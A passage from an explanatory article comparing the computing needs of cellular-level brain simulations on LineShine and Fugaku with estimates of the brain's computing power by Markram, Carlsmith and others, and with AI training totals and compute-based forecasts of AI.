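*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) doubled the number of synapses simulated in September 2026. The simulation used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes and sustained 24 petaflops, about 1% of those nodes' combined peak of 2.2 exaflops. The computation took around 49 minutes, but the paper does not say how much brain activity it simulated, so its speed relative to real time is unknown.

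CerebroSim gets around the memory limit by regenerating synapses instead of storing them. Because the synapses are drawn at random and never change, the program can recreate a neuron's synapses from the same random seed each time it fires, then discard them after use. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of its previous level. The whole model fits on 4,608 nodes at about 31 kilobytes per neuron, nearly 100 times less than a neuron needs in a cellular-level model.

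The trick fails if the synapses can learn, because the seed would not reproduce the changes. Feng and colleagues left learning out, saying that biologists do not know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. So LineShine has run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but not the simulation Markram had in mind when he asked for an exaflop.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The simulation in the table closest to the kind Markram wanted came from outside his projects. In November 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model has 86 connected regions, and its cells and wiring come from the Allen Institute's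 databases. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a measured speed of 442 petaflops, or a little under half an exaflop.

Arkhipov told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments, and that one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to compute. He said such detailed simulations, even much smaller ones, commonly run thousands of times slower than real time.

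This simulation counts as cellular-level by the definition used for Markram's estimate, since its neurons have both branches and ion channels, but they are somewhat simpler than Blue Brain's. Neulite's *Publication* page, from the developers of the simulation software, describes them as "perisomatic", meaning that only the region around the cell body has active channels and the branches conduct passively. The model has no learning, no neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and only crude sensory input. Arkhipov stressed that the result concerned technical feasibility, and that a biologically realistic model would take far more experimental data.

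Feng and colleagues give the run's estimated speed as 7.3 petaflops, under 2% of what Fugaku reaches on the standard benchmark. The run took 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain time for 9 million neurons, which comes to 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron. That is three times Cremonesi and Schürmann's count, which is odd because the neurons in this run are simpler. Perhaps the estimate includes operations whose results the processors discarded.

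### From a mouse cortex to a human brain

With a measured running time for millions of detailed neurons, Markram's exascale figure can be tested without counting operations at all. Suppose that the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and that a one-exaflop machine would use its speed as well as Fugaku did. For the 89 billion neurons in Markram's 2012 article, the slowdown is

32 × (89 × 10^9 / 9 × 10^6) × (0.442 / 1) ≈ 140,000

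Simulating each second of brain activity would take about 39 hours. To run in real time, the simulation would need a machine of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOPS, or 140,000 exaflops. This is about 200 times the 6.6 × 10^20 FLOPS from the cost formula, mostly because the formula assumes peak performance.

Treating every human neuron like a mouse cortex neuron probably overstates the computing needed. About 80% of the human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of them are tiny cells with few branches and synapses. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex reduces the estimated slowdown to about 25,000-fold, or seven hours of computing per simulated second. But the true figure for the cortex is higher, because human cortical neurons are larger than those of a mouse and have more synapses, and spikes would have to travel between many more processors.

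Markram and Schürmann's 2008 figure of half a day per simulated second is within this range. An exaflop is therefore a defensible estimate if the simulation may run tens of thousands of times slower than real time. At these speeds, an hour of experience in a virtual world would take between 3 and 16 years to compute, so it is hard to see how the simulation could do the learning that Markram described to Live Science.

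Memory is the harder limit. Simulating a human brain's 89 billion neurons at the cellular level would take roughly 260 petabytes, at 2.9 megabytes per neuron. LineShine has 13 petabytes, or 576 gigabytes per node, so it could hold about 4.5 billion such neurons, 5% of a human brain, however slowly the simulation ran.

The Fugaku team's simpler neurons need less memory. Arkhipov thinks a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons would fit on Fugaku, which has about 5 petabytes of memory. That implies at most 0.85 megabytes per neuron. At that size, LineShine could hold about 15 billion neurons, nearly as many as a human cortex has, but a whole human brain would still need around 75 petabytes. In 2013 Markram had asked for exascale "with the kind of memory we need", and the machines built since then have reached that speed but don't have enough memory.

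## Other estimates of the brain's computing needs, and forecasts of AI

Markram estimated how fast a computer must be to simulate the brain's cells. People who forecast AI usually ask how fast a computer must be to perform tasks as well as a brain, by any method that works. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares AI models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers. Such a model may need far less computing than a faithful copy of the brain, because its designers can leave out whatever the task doesn't require.

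In a 2005 book, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain's performance would take 10^16 calculations per second, a figure he scaled up from computer models of the hearing system and the cerebellum. He estimated that copying a particular person's brain would take 10^19 calculations per second, which he calculated by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 1,000 calculations per signal.

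The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In 1998 he estimated that a computer could detect edges and motion as well as a retina with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 calculations per second.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, wrote a roadmap for whole-brain emulation, meaning a simulation of a particular brain faithful enough to behave as that brain would. They estimated the computing power needed at each level of biological detail.

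The longest study of task performance is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. It grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to the funder and now head of the AI company Anthropic.

| Estimate | Method | What the computer reproduces | FLOPS |
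| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1998 | Scaling up from the retina | Task performance | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Scaling up from brain regions | Task performance | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Counting signals between neurons | One person's brain | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Counting operations | Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| | | Spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| | | Branches and ion channels | 10^22 |
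| | | Chemical concentrations | 10^25 |
| | | Proteins | 10^26 |
| | | States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| | | Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 |
| | | Single molecules | 10^43 |
| Markram, 2012 | Scaling up from Blue Brain's machines | Branches and ion channels, at an unstated speed | 10^18 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Counting spikes and neurons | Task performance | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | Counting operations | Neurons with five compartments | 1.4 × 10^19 |
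| Schons, 2026 | Counting operations | The simplest neurons | about 10^19 |

### Why the simulation figures differ

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different levels of detail in simulating the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs.

Markram's estimate of one exaflop matches Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating spiking neurons. For the more detailed simulation Markram had in mind, which includes neurons' branches and ion channels, they estimated 10^22 operations per second, or 10,000 times as much. This equals 10^11 operations per second for each neuron, about 12 times Cremonesi and Schürmann's count and roughly what a neuron modeled with thousands of compartments would require. At that rate, an exaflop machine running at its peak would need almost three hours to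 simulate each second of brain activity.

Zanichelli and colleagues kept ion channels but modeled each neuron with only five compartments, compared with 350 in Blue Brain's column. They also assumed time steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, four times as long as Blue Brain's. Their total is still 14 exaflops, because about 98% of the arithmetic is for synapses, and using fewer compartments doesn't reduce it.

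Updating synapses less often would reduce the computation by more. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to lower the total by a few orders of magnitude. The neurons would still need about 3 × 10^17 FLOPS, because their voltages change all the time. The method also works less well when many neurons fire at once, because tracking the events then takes up much of the time saved.

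It doesn't reduce the memory needed, however, since the program must store each synapse's state between spikes. Schons estimates that a human brain with the simplest neurons needs 1 to 3 petabytes, spread over about 20,000 graphics processors that would spend most of their time moving data. El Capitan, one of the American exascale machines, has 5.4 petabytes, which is enough for that model but not for a cellular-level one, which needs 260 to 290 petabytes. Supercomputers' memory has also grown much more slowly than their speed. El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory.

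Schons puts the human brain at about 10 exaflops in a note, but in the main text allows one to ten million operations per second for a simple neuron, which comes to less than one exaflop for 86 billion neurons. The smaller figure may leave out much of the computation for synapses.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter summary, Carlsmith explains his question with an analogy to a brick bridge. If the only known brick bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build one, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, the brain can show that some amount of computing is sufficient without showing that it is necessary.

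He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's working parts. On his view, a process inside a cell matters to performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. Modha had defended point neurons with much the same argument in the cat brain dispute. Carlsmith then counts signals:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second

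The synapses need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS, at 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike. He allows each of the 10^11 neurons another 100 to 1,000,000 operations per second to determine whether it fires, which adds another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS.

Carlsmith's estimate is lower than Blue Brain's because he allows far less computation for each synapse and neuron. Blue Brain updates every synapse 40,000 times per second, using about 45 operations each time, for a total of 1.8 million operations per second. Carlsmith allows between 0.1 and 100 operations per second. Blue Brain's figure is at least 18,000 times higher, mainly because it constantly updates synapses that in a real brain are idle nearly all the time. Cremonesi and Schürmann's count for a cellular-level neuron is also about 8,500 times Carlsmith's highest figure for a neuron.

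The estimate holds only if other processes in the brain add little to the computing power needed. This is less certain for learning, though many of the changes involved are slow, and slow processes need fewer updates per second. The brain also has electric fields, cells other than neurons, and chemical signals that spread between cells. Carlsmith accepts that some of these may matter to performance, but argues that they are generally slower, less precise or less common than ordinary spikes, or less clearly connected to what the brain does.

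Carlsmith checked the range with other methods. Moravec's retina figure, scaled up in several ways, gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But a retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells are much higher, at 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives these little weight, partly because nobody has shown that such networks do the job efficiently.

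Comparing the visual cortex with an image-recognition network gives lower estimates. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 operations per image, so recognising ten images per second, about as many as a person can, takes 10^10 FLOPS. The visual cortex has between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up in proportion gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOPS for the whole brain. The true figure must be higher, since the visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and in 2020 such networks still made mistakes that people would not.

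Physics provides a ceiling of sorts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

If a computer needs no more than one operation for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10^21 FLOPS would be enough. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed that figure.

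He concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOPS is required below 10%. The first figure is a thousandth of Markram's exaflop. In 2020, ten graphics processors costing about $10,000 each could reach 10^15 FLOPS.

These probabilities are Carlsmith's personal judgments, and he warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low numbers. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Blue Brain's machines were far from meeting those conditions, so a computer with a peak of 10^15 FLOPS could fall well short of what is needed even if his estimate is right.

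### The case for 10^21

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that the brain needs at least 10^21 FLOPS, and that human-level AI was therefore unlikely this century. His calculation was

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 time steps per second × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10^21

The first bracket stands for a neuron's synapses and their recent states, and the second for its dendritic branches and their recent states.

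Markram should not have multiplied the two brackets. Doing so counts a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, though each synapse sits on only one branch. A program can add up the synaptic inputs on each branch first and then combine the branches, so the work grows with the number of synapses plus the number of branches. NEURON already does something like this when it solves the cable equation from the tips of the branches inward. The program doesn't need the history either, because a few running variables can hold whatever still matters from earlier time steps.

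Without the extra factors for branches and history, the product falls to 1.7 × 10^17, near the top of Carlsmith's range, and skipping idle synapses would lower it further. This removes the reason for treating 10^21 as a minimum, although the brain may need more than the lower figures, since one operation per synapse per step may be too few.

In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that using such a network for every neuron could take about 10^21 FLOPS, the same number as above, or 10^10 FLOPS per neuron. This per-neuron figure is slightly higher than that of the cellular-level model in Cremonesi and Schürmann's count, so the network saves no computing, though a smaller network might reproduce the same behaviour.

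### Forecasting AI from the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil used their estimates to make forecasts, extending the trend in the price of computing until an affordable machine matched the brain's speed. Moravec expected such machines in the 2020s, and Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Both knew that AI also needs software, but Moravec, whom Carlsmith quotes, believed that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". Kurzweil wrote a chapter on where the software would come from.

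In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and he expected a supercomputer with human-level abilities by 2010. The Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, and by 2008 the fastest machine was a hundred times faster than his estimate required, but there was still no human-level AI in 2010.

Modern AI systems get their software by training, which takes far more computing than running them. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

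His colleague Ajeya Cotra built a forecast around this in 2020. She treated the brain's speed as a guide to how large a capable AI model would be, and then estimated how much training such a model would need. Her lowest estimate assumed that the model could learn as efficiently as a person growing up:

10^15 FLOPS × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^24 operations

For her highest estimate, about 10^41 operations, Cotra assumed that training would have to repeat all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted this and her lower estimates, combined them with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and got a median date of around 2050 for AI that would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Two years later, she moved the date to around 2040.

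An error in the brain estimate changes the answer by the same factor. Replacing 10^15 with Markram's exaflop raises the lowest estimate to 10^27 operations, and using the 6.6 × 10^20 FLOPS that a cellular-level simulation needs to run in real time raises it to 6.6 × 10^29.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a December 2021 essay. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He added that the requirement depends on which algorithms researchers know, and that future algorithms may be nothing like those of 2020. He cited Moravec as an earlier example of such forecasts going wrong, and expected powerful AI to arrive earlier than Cotra's median.

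Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the forecast to set rough bounds on the date and did not expect it to pinpoint the year. If training at some enormous scale would probably work even with familiar methods, AI should arrive by the time that scale becomes affordable, and better methods could only make it arrive sooner. In Cotra's model, the training requirement also fell as algorithms improved.

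In his reply, Karnofsky defends a more modest claim than the one Moravec and Kurzweil made. A limit on how late AI might arrive can still be useful for planning, but it leaves open how much earlier AI might come, which was Yudkowsky's main concern.

### Three years on an exaflop machine

There are now actual training totals to set against the brain estimates. A one-exaflop machine running for about three years does

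10^18 FLOPS × 10^8 seconds = 10^26 operations

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than this to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. According to the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks.

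Anthropic's largest models may have used more. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that a larger model planned for 2027 will take around 1.5 × 10^27 operations, or 48 years on the one-exaflop machine.

The three years are somewhat misleading, because the two fields count different operations. The TOP500 list rates supercomputers on arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits. AI companies train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips can process much faster. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of about 67 teraflops at 64 bits and 990 at 16 bits. About 15,000 H100s therefore have a peak of one exaflop at 64 bits and 15 exaflops at 16 bits. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would finish 10^26 operations in six and a half months. The 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus have a theoretical speed of 100 exaflops at 16 bits, according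 to Zanichelli and colleagues, and would take about a month at the same 40%.

The same 10^26 operations would be enough to simulate a human brain at the cellular level for 42 hours, even on a machine that always ran at its peak. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOPS, they would be enough for about 3,200 years of running a system that performs as well as a brain.

Markram's figure of one exaflop sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the computing power that capable AI needs. It isn't a minimum because Anthropic trained its models without simulating any cells. A working brain simulation would show that the computing power it used is enough, but at one exaflop the simulation would run far slower than a human brain. The closest figure to a maximum in Markram's approach is the 6.6 × 10^20 FLOPS needed to run the simulation in real time. That is close to the 10^21 FLOPS that Carlsmith thinks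 is very probably enough, but it is a maximum only if cellular detail captures everything that matters.

### When emulation becomes possible

Exascale machines have existed since 2022, but Schons does not expect the first emulation of a human brain until the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. A convincing emulation of a mouse brain might come in the 2030s for about a billion dollars.

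The main obstacle to brain emulation is a lack of data about real brains. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half of its neurons, for a few minutes, while the animal is held still. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that mapping a human brain's wiring would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel for a decade. Newer methods that swell the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see the synapses may be much cheaper.

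AI can already do much of the work of tracing neurons through images of brain tissue. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much, because preparing and scanning tissue takes time no matter how good the software is. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any one person's memories.

The computing requirement could be far above or below Markram's figure. If an emulation has to track the location of each protein complex in the cell, it will take 10^30 FLOPS by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, a trillion times Markram's figure. If simple neuron models are enough, large AI clusters may already have the speed and memory to emulate a human brain, but nobody has the brain measurements needed to build the emulation.
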